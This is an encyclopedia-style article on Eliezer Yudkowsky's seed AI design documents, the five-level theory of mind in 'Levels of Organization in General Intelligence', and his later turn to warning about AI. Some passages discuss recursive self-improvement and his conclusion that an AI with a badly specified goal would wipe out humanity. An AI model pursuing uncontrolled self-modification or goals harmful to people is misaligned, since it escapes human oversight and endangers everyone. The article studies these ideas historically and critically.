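# Yudkowsky's Seed AI Writings and "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence"

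## What a seed AI is and how the idea was developed

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to understand and rewrite its own program, so that each improvement leaves it better able to find the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, developed the idea between 1998 and 2002 in long design documents that he posted online. The main ones are *Coding a Transhuman AI* (CaTAI), *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (GISAI) and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (LOGI, 2002), which came out in print in 2007. "Transhuman" in these texts means smarter than human. Yudkowsky wrote them as plans for a machine he intended to build with a small team, and in 2000 he co-founded a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build it.

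Nobody built the seed AI Yudkowsky proposed, and he later came to think it shouldn't be built. He is now much better known for warning about AI than for trying to design it. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, named him and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the people most responsible for popularizing the fear that misaligned AI could wipe out humanity.

### Definition

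In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI* (24 November 1999), Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses that new intelligence to redesign itself again. This continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom. An AI that got that far could presumably make whatever hardware it lacked.

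LOGI defines a seed AI more briefly, as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, a mind's improvements to itself make it better at finding further improvements. Yudkowsky had settled on the wording of this definition by the spring of 2001, when he used it in a notice that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, posted under the title *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

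Under the 1999 wording, a program had to understand its own code to count as a seed AI, and no program of the time came close. The later wording defines a seed AI by what its builders are aiming for, so an early program with little intelligence can qualify. In LOGI, Yudkowsky expected seed AI to begin this way. The early AI would improve only small parts of itself, using simple performance measures supplied by the programmers, who would do nearly all of the important work. The later wording also dropped the nanotechnology endpoint.

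Yudkowsky used a third formula in a February 2002 message titled *Re: AI:This is how we do it*: seed AI is general AI plus self-improving AI plus Friendly AI. "Friendly" was his term for an AI whose goals are benevolent toward humanity. Taken literally, this formula would exclude a self-improving AI with bad goals. LOGI, which he released two months later, does not require a seed AI to be Friendly, and its wording is the one to use.

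An optimizing compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and makes the result run faster, falls outside the definition of a seed AI. It may make a very large number of improvements, but it applies a fixed set of routines until it runs out of places to apply them. The optimized program still does what it did before, and the process generates no new ideas. Yudkowsky thought that any supposed AI without substantial intelligence would stay at this level permanently.

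He also argued against trying to grow a mind from an unintelligent core, meaning a simple program that modifies itself. Recursive self-improvement, he wrote in LOGI, is "not a cheap way to achieve AI", because somebody has to solve general intelligence first. Yet two years earlier, in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he had called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, used rules of thumb to modify other rules of thumb and had nothing like general intelligence. LOGI also concedes that an unintelligent core might work in theory, since evolution produced human minds without any intelligence of its own. This possibility disturbed Yudkowsky because he could see no way to give such a system anything like human morality.

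### What Yudkowsky coined and what he inherited

As far as the record shows, Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI". He claimed it in the message of November 1999, and a correspondent answered that a philosophy list had discussed "seed AI" about eight months earlier, apparently in the sense of artificial life. In *Re: seed AI* (1999), Yudkowsky replied that he had published the term before that, but acknowledged that artificial-life researchers might have reinvented it with another meaning. The dates support him, since his announcement of CaTAI, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* (1998), went out on 7 September 1998. It lists a chapter called "Seed AIs" and offers "The Art of Seed AIs" as an alternative title for the whole work.

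The statistician I. J. Good set out the underlying idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

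Parts of the idea are older. Muehlhauser (2012), tracing its history, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1948 that automata below a certain level of complexity can produce only automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can reproduce themselves or construct "higher entities". The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. Yudkowsky adopted Vinge's name for this prospect, "Singularity", and in his plan of 2000 used it to mean the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence.

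A seed AI still differs from Good's machine in ways that affect the argument. Good began above the human level and asked what would follow, without addressing in that argument how anyone would get there. Yudkowsky's machine is "initially dumber than human", in the words of his 2000 plan, and self-improvement is supposed to carry it part of the way up. Good's machine builds successors, whereas a seed AI rewrites itself. Good also defined an ultraintelligent machine only by its performance, so his definition would fit one that nobody had designed to modify itself.

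It is hard to tell how much Yudkowsky took directly from Good in these years. LOGI's list of earlier writers who speculated that transhuman AI would soon follow human-level AI includes Vinge but not Good. Yudkowsky credited Good later, most fully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he treats the explosion as Good's thesis and analyzes it. In 1998 he added a name and a research program to the idea. He proposed to build the capacity for self-improvement into the design from the beginning and to work out in detail what sort of mind could use it.

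### The texts

CaTAI began as a reply to the philosopher Max More, who had challenged the claim that human-level AI implies transhuman AI. Yudkowsky, then eighteen, tried to write down every principle that would affect such an AI's path, and he recalled realizing that the reply needed its own page. The version he announced was 210 kilobytes long and about half complete. It already had chapters on how an AI's symbols get their meaning, specialized modules for particular domains, interim goal systems, and why the AI should have no Asimov-style laws.

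The next June a reader asked whether he had started building. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999) that he needed massive hardware, open-source volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and the will of the computing community to do it. In the meantime, he was working on a programming language. *The Plan to Singularity* (January 2000) set out a strategy for meeting these needs. Volunteers would develop a core AI architecture in the open, businesses would adopt it to cut the cost of software, and the industry that grew around it would supply the labor and computing power for a seed AI.

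CaTAI 2.0a replaced that strategy within months. Yudkowsky released it on 18 May 2000 and claimed in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". He now believed he understood the problem well enough to need far fewer resources, and he marked much of the earlier plan obsolete. Under the new plan, a private research team would design the seed AI without the support of an open-source industry. On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its original mission was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

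GISAI, a document the length of a short book, was published on the Institute's behalf on 18 May 2001. It presented the theory in enough detail to cover particular mental operations. In a message from that summer, Yudkowsky refers to its section on concepts for how an AI might represent "three billiard balls" by retrieving a remembered prototype and matching objects one to one.

LOGI followed in April 2002 and was meant for different readers, because the editors Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin had requested it as a chapter for an academic collection. Yudkowsky rebuilt the theory on evolutionary psychology, arranged it in five levels from code up to deliberation, and kept seed AI for the last of the chapter's three parts. The collection, *Artificial General Intelligence*, did not appear until 2007. Its editors explain that some chapters come close to pure theory, and that they chose these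 partly because the ideas seemed likely to lead to technical detail in the medium term. Yudkowsky had moved on from LOGI by then. Garfinkel quotes a recruiting page, which he dates to 2005 at the latest, where Yudkowsky told prospective programmers that the project would use LOGI's successor, a considerably deeper theory than the one online.

### The building plan

Yudkowsky described the order of work most concretely in *Milestones for GISAI*, a message of 5 August 2001. The first milestone is that the parts work in isolation. The next is that they work together to produce one "choreographed" thought. The programmers choose the thought in advance, work out what every component must contribute to it, and debug the system until the thought runs. They may not write code just for that thought, so the machinery has to be general even though they have only got it to work once.

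From there the plan splits into three tracks, for symbols, thoughts and deliberation. The programmers start the symbol track by writing the symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, then move on to harder cases such as "three sets of four billiard balls" and then "number". Next they delete "three" and see whether the system can form it again, at first with choreography and later unaided, in a model world where the symbol is obvious and useful. Forming "number" unaided comes last, and Yudkowsky expected it to be extremely difficult. The thought track starts with fixed templates that have a few blanks and progresses to structures as free as grammatical sentences. On the deliberation track, the system learns to use one thought to trigger another until real sequences occur.

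Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe only after it could form real sequences of thoughts. Any programming student can write a program that plays the game perfectly, but he thought a machine would need far more developed abilities to learn even a trivial game by thinking about it.

He grouped the whole effort into three stages:

- a reach for general intelligence, during which self-modification is still unintelligent;
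- self-modification that draws on general intelligence, ending when the AI rewrites itself in machine code of its own making;
- raising its skills, above all in design, to human level, or adding hardware, until the Singularity.

Yudkowsky expected the work in the last stage to look more like teaching than programming. For safety, he also required the structure of the AI's Friendliness to be complete before the AI moved into its own machine code or showed significant creativity in modeling itself.

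The Institute planned to use Flare, a new programming language, for the early stages, and began developing it in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin. According to its documentation, as quoted by Garfinkel, Flare would solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Yudkowsky was more careful in the August message, calling Flare necessary but denying that it would shape the AI. The Institute cancelled Flare in 2003.

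In the message of February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that 80% of the labor would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving and 10% into making it Friendly. He gave no derivation. The 80% figure fits LOGI, which is mostly about general intelligence, but his later career contradicts the 10% figure for Friendliness.

### The forecast

AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 1996 calculation by Yudkowsky that pointed to 2021, based on hardware trends and a simple model of machines speeding up their own development. The 2000 plan set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, but he said explicitly that this was a deadline and not the most likely date. He feared that nanotechnological weapons would destroy humanity if AI did not come first.

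Critics cite a forecast that Yudkowsky made in 2001. According to Garfinkel, he expected a "final stage AI" to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". This prediction about his own project failed, as the Institute had not produced a seed AI by the end of 2020. LOGI ends with a promise to start building as soon as the Institute found funding. According to the timeline, Yudkowsky was still looking for "extremely bright programmers" a year later and hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. Garfinkel admits that he picked his examples to show Yudkowsky's forecasting at its worst, but this one needs little interpretation. Vinge gave a wider range. In his talk notes *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he recalled saying that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by those dates.

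### From building it to banning it

In LOGI, Yudkowsky had no doubt that someone should build a seed AI. He wrote that he pursued it as a means to transhuman AI, because civilization would "benefit greatly" from breaking the upper bound on intelligence that had held for fifty thousand years, and might soon need to break it to survive. In the plan of 2000, he went further and urged supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI development, "or evade those regulations if they are successful".

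Yudkowsky described his change of mind in autobiographical blog posts in September 2008. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he recalls that in 2001 he still treated Friendliness as a precaution, in case it turned out to be needed. Some time after drafting LOGI, he arrived at the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes, whether or not it resembles a mind. On this view, an AI would steer toward whatever its goal function specified, and its intelligence would not correct a bad goal. He looked again at the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would "definitely, no two ways about it, pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He had missed this for six years. Another post, "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", followed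 on 30 September (LessWrong, 2008).

The Institute still intended to build a general AI, and its stated mission from 2007 was to develop a "safe, stable and self-modifying" one. Only in 2013, the year it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did its mission change to ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. Building one remained a step to take if necessary. Garfinkel also complains, fairly, that the retrospective posts discuss Yudkowsky's blindness to the danger but say very little about his overconfidence that he could build such an AI.

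Yudkowsky later reversed his position completely. By 2022 he was writing that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, which is how to give such a system goals that people can live with. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for governments to shut down all large training runs, including those of their own militaries. A review in Lawfare of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, found his pessimism unchanged. In the book, they propose an international treaty to stop all work that could produce superintelligence, and Soares told The Spectator that states should back it with military force. According to a hostile review in Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, the two also want to make AI research a crime and forbid anyone to own more than eight advanced AI chips without oversight. Such a law would cover the project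 that Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute to pursue.

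## The five-level theory of mind

Most of LOGI sets out a theory of mind called deliberative general intelligence (DGI). According to the theory, a mind needs five layers: code (or neurons, in a brain), senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Each layer supplies the raw material for the one above it. Yudkowsky calls such a mind a supersystem, meaning a set of interdependent parts that each do some internal job for the others. He compares these parts to the heart, which doesn't catch prey but which the animal needs to survive.

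### Physics envy and the missing layers

"Physics envy" is Yudkowsky's term for the hope that one simple process underlies all of intelligence, as a few equations underlie many physical phenomena. He thought this hope explained most of AI's first fifty years. Researchers would pick one feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, promote it as the key to intelligence, and drop it when the promised abilities failed to appear. Few of them reused one another's methods, because they treated older programs as refuted hypotheses rather than sources of useful parts.

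Yudkowsky's own view came from evolutionary psychology. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby had argued that evolution doesn't tend to favor simple, general designs, so studying an organism is more like reverse engineering than physics. The human cortex has 52 anatomically distinct areas in each hemisphere, and Yudkowsky expected an AI to need roughly the same order of complexity. But a complicated brain doesn't prove that a simpler design is impossible. He partly conceded this, saying that evolution may have built thinking on top of the senses merely because the senses were already there, so it wasn't absurd for early researchers to try leaving them out.

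Yudkowsky thought the worst mistake in AI was to build a high-level process without the layers beneath it. Many classical programs, for example, represented the concept of a hamburger as a bare label linked to other labels in a "semantic net". To show what goes wrong, he imagined researchers who want a machine to do arithmetic but don't know how addition works. A real processor treats each number as a row of binary digits and combines the digits under fixed rules, so one small circuit handles every case. The researchers see each number only as a whole, so they set out to store each sum as a separate fact, such as "twenty-one plus sixteen is thirty-seven". A 32-bit number can take 2^32 values, so a complete table of pairs needs 2^64 entries, or about 18 billion billion.

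Yudkowsky gives this imaginary field the same kinds of troubles as real AI. It has a "common-sense problem" for addition, Internet projects to collect sums, philosophers who debate how "thirty-seven" gets its meaning, and futurists who blame past failures on slow computers. He admits that the analogy doesn't prove that real AI researchers made the same error. He also thinks semantic nets are worse than the table of sums. A stranger could study the table and work out that it was about addition, but if someone replaced every label in a semantic net with a random code, nobody could tell whether a code had meant "hamburger" or "chair".

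### Code and sensory modalities

Code is the bottom level, and Yudkowsky wanted programmers to do less with it than they were used to. Programmers ordinarily work out how to solve a problem and then translate the solution into instructions. If they approach AI the same way, they will write code that solves particular problems, when the job is to build a mind that can solve them. In DGI, programmers write the senses and other basic machinery, and the AI has to learn or invent the rest.

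They can't simply copy the brain's methods, either. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in under a second takes fewer than 200 steps in sequence, though trillions of connections may work in parallel. A computer of 2002 could run billions of steps a second in sequence but few at once. If the brain recalls a memory by comparing the present scene with everything it has stored, a computer might need a different method, such as grouping similar memories so that it has fewer to search. Code is also more fragile than neural tissue. One wrong bit can crash a program, but a small fault in a neural circuit usually makes its output only slightly worse.

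The next level consists of sensory modalities, such as vision. A modality contains feature detectors arranged in layers. In human vision, the early layers pick out contrasts and edges, and later ones use these to find surfaces and objects. DGI also requires feature controllers, which run the same process backwards, from a high-level feature such as "pyramid" down to the details of a mental image. Yudkowsky cited an estimate that a cat has about a million nerve fibers running to the visual cortex from a relay station deeper in the brain, and ten million running back. Neuroscientists had no agreed explanation for the return fibers. Yudkowsky thought they might carry imagery, but acknowledged that feature controllers were consistent with established theory without being part of it.

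Yudkowsky thought a modality should pick out invariants, the properties of a thing that stay constant while its appearance changes. He took the idea from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on why people have three types of color receptor. Natural daylight varies along three dimensions (light to dark, yellow to blue, and red to green), so three receptors are exactly enough to correct for the lighting and make a surface look the same color at noon and at sunset. They are too few to tell all natural surfaces apart, because the way surfaces reflect light varies along five to seven dimensions. For an AI's first senses, Yudkowsky suggested much simpler worlds than ours, such as a table of simulated billiard balls or a 100-by-100 Go board. He also proposed a sense for program code, which matters more to his account of self-improvement.

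### Concepts

An AI learns its concepts from experience. Each concept has a concept kernel at its center, a stored pattern that lets the mind recognize instances of the concept and alter a mental image to fit it. The AI must also be able to learn the kernel with a practical amount of computing. Yudkowsky thought that each of these three requirements was hard to meet and that the fundamental challenge was meeting all of them with one representation.

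His simplest example is "red". Suppose an AI plays a game in which only red objects open a lock. The colors of these objects cluster more tightly than those of the other objects, and the AI stores the cluster's center and spread as the kernel. To recognize red, it checks whether an object's color falls within the cluster. To imagine a red lemon, it sends the central value to the controller for surface color, which leaves the lemon's shape and texture unchanged, whereas painting every point the same red would produce only a flat, lemon-shaped patch.

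This method works only when the AI already perceives the relevant feature. It can't detect even a correlation between two features. Yudkowsky expected a mind to need many ways to form concepts, but this is the only one he describes in enough detail to program.

Combining concepts is harder still. When asked to picture a "triangular light bulb", Yudkowsky saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges on a bulb's square base. He thinks this took several steps, all in less than a second. His mind must have selected shape as the relevant part of "triangular", found that a flat triangle clashed with a solid bulb, and substituted a pyramid. It must then have smoothed the edges because sharp glass cuts people. He offers this as an illustration, not evidence, since introspection doesn't reveal most of the process.

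The central idea of this layer is that concepts are made out of perceptual experience and combine to produce imagery. While editing a draft, Yudkowsky discovered that the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou had already published this idea in 1999, and he gave Barsalou full credit.

### Thoughts and deliberation

A thought is a structure of concepts that the mind puts together for the occasion. A spoken sentence is the typical example. Yudkowsky calls a process that suggests thoughts a "sequitur." One sequitur might detect that an object fits a concept and suggest "X is a Y!" The mind then checks the suggestion against whatever else it is imagining, and the thought surfaces if, for example, it bears on an open question or contradicts a belief. Surfacing shifts attention, which makes "Why is X a Y?" a likely next thought.

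The mind also has to keep track of what each belief depends on. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an object is blue and a 50% chance that blue objects are large. If the two beliefs are independent, there is a 25% chance that the object is blue and therefore large. But if both come from a single report that is 50% likely to be right, they are either both true or both false, and the chance is 50%. A mind that stored only the two percentages couldn't tell these cases apart.

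Deliberation consists of sequences of thoughts, and it is where the mind explains, predicts, plans and designs. Yudkowsky grades the connection, or "binding", between a mind's model and the world by what the mind can do with it:

- sensory: parts of the model correspond to things in the world;
- predictive: the model correctly forecasts events;
- decisive: the mind can forecast the results of several actions and choose the best;
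- manipulative: the mind can start from a result it wants and invent actions that bring it about.

A sensory binding is the easiest kind to claim falsely, because the correspondence may exist only in the programmer's head. Decisive bindings work when there are few options, such as twenty actions that an AI can try out in imagination. But there are about 141 trillion ten-letter strings, so an AI has to reason backward from the goal to write a useful one.

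Goals follow the standard rule of expected utility. The mind values some events for their own sake, and the total value of an action A is its own intrinsic value plus that of every event E it may lead to, weighted by probability:

U(A) = u(A) + Σ P(E | A) × u(E)

Subgoals save the mind from recalculating all of this at every step. If C leads to something valuable and B leads to C, then B inherits C's desirability, but only to the extent that B leads to the valuable result. The AI has no reason to act to bring about an outcome that will happen whatever it does. B must also help cause the result, not just predict it. A rooster's crow predicts sunrise, but waking the rooster won't make the sun rise. Yudkowsky left the question of what a mind should value to his separate writings on Friendly AI.

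### How an AI could learn "five"

The most fully worked example in LOGI concerns an AI that has no built-in ability to count. On the classical view of abstraction, one forms a concept by ignoring everything except the relevant feature, as when one attends to an object's color and forgets its shape. That can't produce "five" in this AI, because number isn't among the features it perceives. Yudkowsky proposes that it build up the concept in stages:

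1. Object permanence: the AI expects that objects don't vanish or appear from nowhere. Its senses should supply most of this.
2. Unique correspondence: by putting pegs in holes, it learns that one peg can't fill two holes and two pegs won't fit in one.
3. Complete mapping: it learns to notice when a pairing leaves something over.
4. One-to-one matching: it combines these ideas and can tell when two groups pair off exactly.
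5. Five: it notices that every correct answer in some task matches the same remembered group. It keeps that group as its exemplar and uses the matching as its test.

To test whether a new group has five members, the AI recalls the exemplar and pairs the exemplar's members with those of the new group until one side runs out. If neither side has anything left over, the new group has five members.

The programmers would teach each stage through a small task. For one-to-one matching, the AI might have to divide nine pegs among three rooms with four, three and two holes before trying any of them. For "five", it might pass through a series of gates by choosing among four groups of balls at each one. Ten correct choices in a row would count as success, and an AI guessing at random would manage that about once in a million attempts.

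The AI might still learn the wrong concept. If every ball takes about the same time to process, it could form the concept "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand" and pass the test without any idea of number. Yudkowsky cites a real case where infants who seemed to respond to the number of objects turned out to be responding to the total length of the objects' outlines.

Building "five" this way is useful because the AI can alter the parts. If it allows leftovers in the exemplar, the test becomes "at most five". If it allows leftovers in the new group, the test becomes "at least five" (the 2002 draft mistakenly swaps these two results). Requiring a leftover in the new group gives "more than five", and comparing two visible groups with each other instead of with the exemplar gives "the same number as".

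Programmers could instead write a counter that recognizes every number up to about four billion. The counter would be faster, but Yudkowsky objects that the resulting concept would be opaque, because the AI couldn't take it apart and make "at most five" from the pieces, and isolated, because the AI would never have learned neighboring ideas such as pairing and leftovers. A counter for billiard balls also wouldn't count groups of balls, or the AI's own thoughts, unless the programmers had planned for that. He grants that any sensible developer would plan for counting, but he uses "five" to stand for all the concepts that nobody thinks of in advance.

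The example is persuasive about how "five" could break down into reusable parts, but less persuasive about how a program would find them. At the last stage, the AI has to notice one particular relation among all those it could check, and Yudkowsky gives no algorithm for this search and no estimate of how much computation it would take. The tasks also assume that the AI already understands what a button is and which group it belongs to. He proposed working around this with temporary, hand-made concepts, which he called cheating.

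### Reception and Yudkowsky's later view

In *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, Yudkowsky described the paper as the Institute's "shot" at a general theory of intelligence. The paper itself is more modest and calls its account descriptive rather than constructive, meaning that it describes what the parts of a mind do but does not specify programs that would do it. It reports no implementation or experiment. Yudkowsky thought the theory could be tested either by comparing it with the evidence from psychology and neuroscience or by building a mind. He chose to build one, but the project never got that far, and nobody else seems to have implemented the theory.

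Early responses did little to test the theory. One reader on the SL4 mailing list, where Yudkowsky had circulated the paper, commented on it passage by passage, adding references on working memory and remarking that the brain seems to store verbs and nouns in different regions. The editors of *Artificial General Intelligence* called DGI an original and detailed cognitive-science theory, but placed it "still at the conceptual-design phase". They estimated that their own system, Novamente, was about 25% implemented, and a company was already using it to analyze genetic data.

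The same volume contains just the sort of work Yudkowsky had warned against. Jürgen Schmidhuber's OOPS, for example, searches through all possible programs, giving more running time to those that look promising and keeping solutions for reuse. It had solved the Towers of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving stacked disks. The editors point out that this is a long way from general intelligence, but it was a working result from a simple principle, and DGI had no working results.

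Yudkowsky soon moved on to what he called a deeper theory. His later essay *Dreams of AI Design*, on the site Read the Sequences, is addressed to would-be builders of general AI and doesn't target LOGI in particular. It argues that living inside a mind teaches people very little about how to build one, and that the real work of AI is "reducing the mental to the non-mental". LOGI only partly meets this standard. It reduces the kernel for "red" to a few numbers and a comparison, but for most sequiturs it explains what they should suggest without explaining how they would do it.

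### Comparison with deep learning

Neural networks have since provided the hardest test of the theory. Yudkowsky classed them as generic but not general. He thought people could train them on any problem that yields to small improvements, given enough computing power, but he regarded each network as a standalone tool rather than a mind. The large language models of 2025 and 2026 don't fit that description. Developers train one network of fairly uniform design, first to predict text and then to do well on a wide range of tasks, and it can write software, prove theorems and discuss almost any subject. Nobody programs sequiturs or concept kernels into it. This success lends some support to the futurists in the addition story, who blamed their failures on slow computers.

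He also expected language to come late, perhaps as an ordinary skill that an AI would pick up once it could think. With language models, it came first. These models receive words as arbitrary code numbers, much like the randomly renamed labels in his criticism of semantic nets. But they learn from an enormous number of examples of words in use, whereas a semantic net held a limited set of relations that people had typed in. This supports his complaint about hand-entered knowledge but counts against his claim that concepts must grow out of something like sight or touch.

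A defender of DGI can reply that the theory describes what a mind contains, however it got there, and that trained networks may develop their own levels of organization. There is good evidence that some do. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, examined a network trained to recognize images and found that it detected cars by combining detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies that no one had programmed.

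In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues described an experiment similar to the addition story. They trained a small network on sums that wrap around at 113, as hours do at twelve. At first the network memorized its training examples, much like the researchers' table in the story. With further training it developed a general method that treats numbers as rotations around a circle and adds them by combining the rotations.

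Researchers have also found something like a concept kernel in a language model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic identified a pattern of activity in one of the company's models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When they artificially strengthened it, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers. The same learned feature was therefore involved in both recognizing the bridge and imposing it, although the imposing resulted from the researchers' intervention.

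These findings support the idea that capable minds have layered structure, but not Yudkowsky's conclusion that AI's builders must work out the right layers and design them in. His argument against physics envy conflates the complexity of a mind with the complexity of the process that produces it. Evolution, his own main example, is a simple process that produced a very complicated brain.

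## How self-improvement was supposed to work

In the last part of LOGI, Yudkowsky assumes that someone has built a general intelligence with the five levels and asks what it could do with access to its own code. He starts by comparing evolution, which designed the human mind, with the programmers who would design an artificial one.

### Evolution and designers

Evolution works by trial and error. Mutations are random, each trial involves a whole organism, and success depends only on conditions that the organism's ancestors met. Yudkowsky describes it as the extreme case of design "where intelligence equals zero". Enormous amounts of time make up for this, but evolution still can't make several changes at once when they are useful only in combination. If an eye needed five independent genes, and 20% of a population carried each one, only one animal in 3,125 would have all five. So each part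 has to become common for some other reason before the next can build on it.

The genetic code is an example of a convention that is hard for evolution to change. DNA specifies proteins in three-letter units called codons. The 64 codons encode only 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and a stop signal, so many codons are redundant. If evolution reassigned a redundant codon to a new amino acid, new kinds of protein would become possible, but every gene that already used the codon would be corrupted unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. A programmer can change a convention in a large program by updating every place that relies on it together.

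Biology has a few exceptions, but they fit the argument. Human mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, translate one of the usual stop codons as an amino acid. Their own DNA encodes only 13 proteins, so changing the code could disrupt very few of them.

Nearly all of the human brain evolved before anyone could reason deliberately. Yudkowsky thought that the 50,000 to 100,000 years since then had been too short for evolution to rebuild the older parts around reasoning. An AI could develop in the opposite order, starting with a version that was crude at everything but had all its main parts working together. Its builders could then use whatever intelligence it had while they worked on the rest. But he expected evolution had put more total work into the brain's lower levels than a programming team could match.

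### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky divides a self-improving process into an improver and a stock of content. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays the same while the content grows and makes further additions easier. In human evolution, for example, adaptations for language and intelligence made more adaptations possible, but natural selection itself did not improve. In culture, knowledge has grown exponentially because knowing things makes it easier to learn more, but the brains doing the learning have hardly changed.

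In strong self-improvement, additions to the content also make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky knew of no natural process that worked this way.

LOGI contains no equations, but a simple one can express the difference. Let K be the amount of knowledge, and c the ability of the mind that adds to it. The rate at which knowledge grows is then

dK/dt = cK

In the weak case c is constant, and K grows exponentially. In the strong case c rises with K. If c starts close to zero, progress may be very slow for a long time. If c keeps rising without limit, growth will eventually outpace any exponential. Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in words, arguing that the history of culture doesn't limit how slowly a young seed AI could improve or how quickly a mature one could.

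The division is less clean for people than he suggests. Writing, mathematical notation and computers let people solve problems their ancestors could not solve with the same brains, so culture does improve the improver to some extent. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, led a team in the 1960s that tried to exploit this effect by building computer tools to help it build better tools. The economist Robin Hanson raised Engelbart's case in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Engelbart's team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Yudkowsky attributed this partly to a lack of "recursivity", meaning that the team's output was slow to increase its ability to produce more.

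### Self-encapsulation

When an AI improves one of its own parts, that part becomes partly the AI's own work. If the AI later becomes smarter, it may be able to improve the part again. Yudkowsky calls this "self-encapsulation". Suppose an AI rewrites the routine that searches its memory, and the programmers then improve the AI's reasoning. The smarter AI may find a better method for the routine that it couldn't have thought of the first time, which would give the programmers a second improvement without any more work.

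The second improvement won't necessarily lead to a third. If the AI has rewritten only a few small components, the further gains that follow will be much smaller than what the programmers contribute directly. An improvement leads to more further gains when the AI has rewritten more of itself and can work at deeper levels. It needs relatively little intelligence to improve its acquired expertise, more to improve its general talents, and more still to improve the mechanisms that produce those talents.

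Yudkowsky warned against treating recursive self-improvement as a shortcut to general intelligence, because an AI with little intelligence can't understand enough of itself to start a long chain of improvements.

### Advantages of an artificial mind

Yudkowsky lists ten advantages that artificial minds might have over human ones. The one he develops furthest is a codic modality, a built-in sense for program code. He compares a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and has to paint one pixel at a time.

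Programmers often use a "stack", for example, which is a list where the last item added is the first one removed. They can store it in adjacent memory slots or as scattered items that each point to the next. The two programs look different, and a person has to work out that they do the same job. An AI with a codic modality might perceive this directly, as people recognize the same chair from two angles. Yudkowsky thought such an AI could outdo people at programming before it matched their general intelligence.

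Later evidence supports Yudkowsky's prediction but not his explanation. Anthropic asks each new version of its model Claude to speed up code that trains a small AI model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast on average in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Anthropic still found large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose. So Claude surpassed people at one kind of programming before it had their range of abilities, but it is a language model with no specially designed sense for code.

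Another advantage is introspection. People can think about their own thoughts, but they can't watch a memory form or inspect the pattern they use to recognize a cat. An AI might observe and correct such processes. This would have been easier in the system Yudkowsky planned than in a modern neural network, because programmers would have written many of the planned system's parts for known purposes. A neural network's behavior depends on billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and access to those numbers doesn't by itself explain what they do.

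Computers also have an advantage in serial speed, the rate at which they carry out successive steps. A chip that runs two billion steps a second is ten million times faster than a neuron, which can fire at most 200 times a second. An AI wouldn't necessarily think that much faster, because the brain does so much in parallel. Yudkowsky believed that the brain's total processing power far exceeded that of any computer in 2002, and that an AI would have to use up serial speed to imitate parallel work. He was most confident of a large gain in simple, routine thinking.

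Finally, an AI can add hardware. Over about five million years, the brains of human ancestors tripled in size relative to their bodies. The prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, also grew to twice the size expected in a primate with a brain that large. Yudkowsky multiplied these to get a sixfold increase and correctly calculated that computing power would grow as much in 3.9 years if it doubled every 18 months (log₂ 6, or about 2.58, doublings). The comparison is loose because neither brain volume nor processing power measures intelligence. He acknowledged that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware.

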